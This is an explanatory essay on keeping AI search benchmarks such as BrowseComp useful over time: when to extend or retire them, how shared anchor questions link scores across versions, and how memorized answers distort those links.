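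One reason to extend an old benchmark instead of replacing it is that much of the labor-intensive work is already done. *RIVO* (2026) keeps the original documents from BrowseComp-Plus and adds 30,206 more, including newly verified evidence. Four PhD students checked that each question they kept had a path of evidence to its answer. Adding documents does not help if models have already memorized the questions, because it leaves the closed-book score unchanged.

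A benchmark does not have to be retired for every use. BrowseComp barely separates the leading models in OpenAI's table, but OpenRouter can still use it to compare search engines. With GPT-5.6 Luna and 25 turns, scores ranged from 56.0% to 74.0% depending on the engine. Small models also still have plenty of room to improve. The argument for retiring BrowseComp completely is that people misuse old benchmarks. As long as launch tables include it, some readers will take a one-point lead as evidence of better searching.

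Replacing a benchmark's questions makes old and new scores impossible to compare unless the versions have something in common. Test designers in education usually keep some of the old questions for this reason. Suppose a new version has 300 old questions and 700 new ones. An older system scored 60% on the 300 old questions. A newer system also scores 60% on them, but only 40% on the new ones. The new questions must be harder, and because the two systems appear equally capable, the older one would probably have scored about 40% on them too. This estimate is approximate because, with 300 shared questions and scores near 60%, the systems could differ by almost 8 points even though their scores match.

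Shared questions work only if models have not learned their answers. If the newer system scored 75% on the old questions partly because it had memorized some answers, it would look more capable than it is, and the new questions would look harder than they are. Builders can guard against this by keeping the shared questions private and testing models on them without tools. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which compares AI prices over time, links whole benchmarks in a similar way. It first fits ten "anchor" benchmarks that connect older and newer models and still separate the recent ones, then adds the other benchmarks without letting them change the anchors. To check for contamination, it repeats the calculation with a different set of anchors.

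Benchmarks of recent facts cannot rely for long on questions shared between versions, because a question about last spring's news no longer tests search once models have trained on that news. Their builders instead need to run some of the same models on both versions. This requires developers to keep old models available and the evidence for the old questions to remain online or in an archive.
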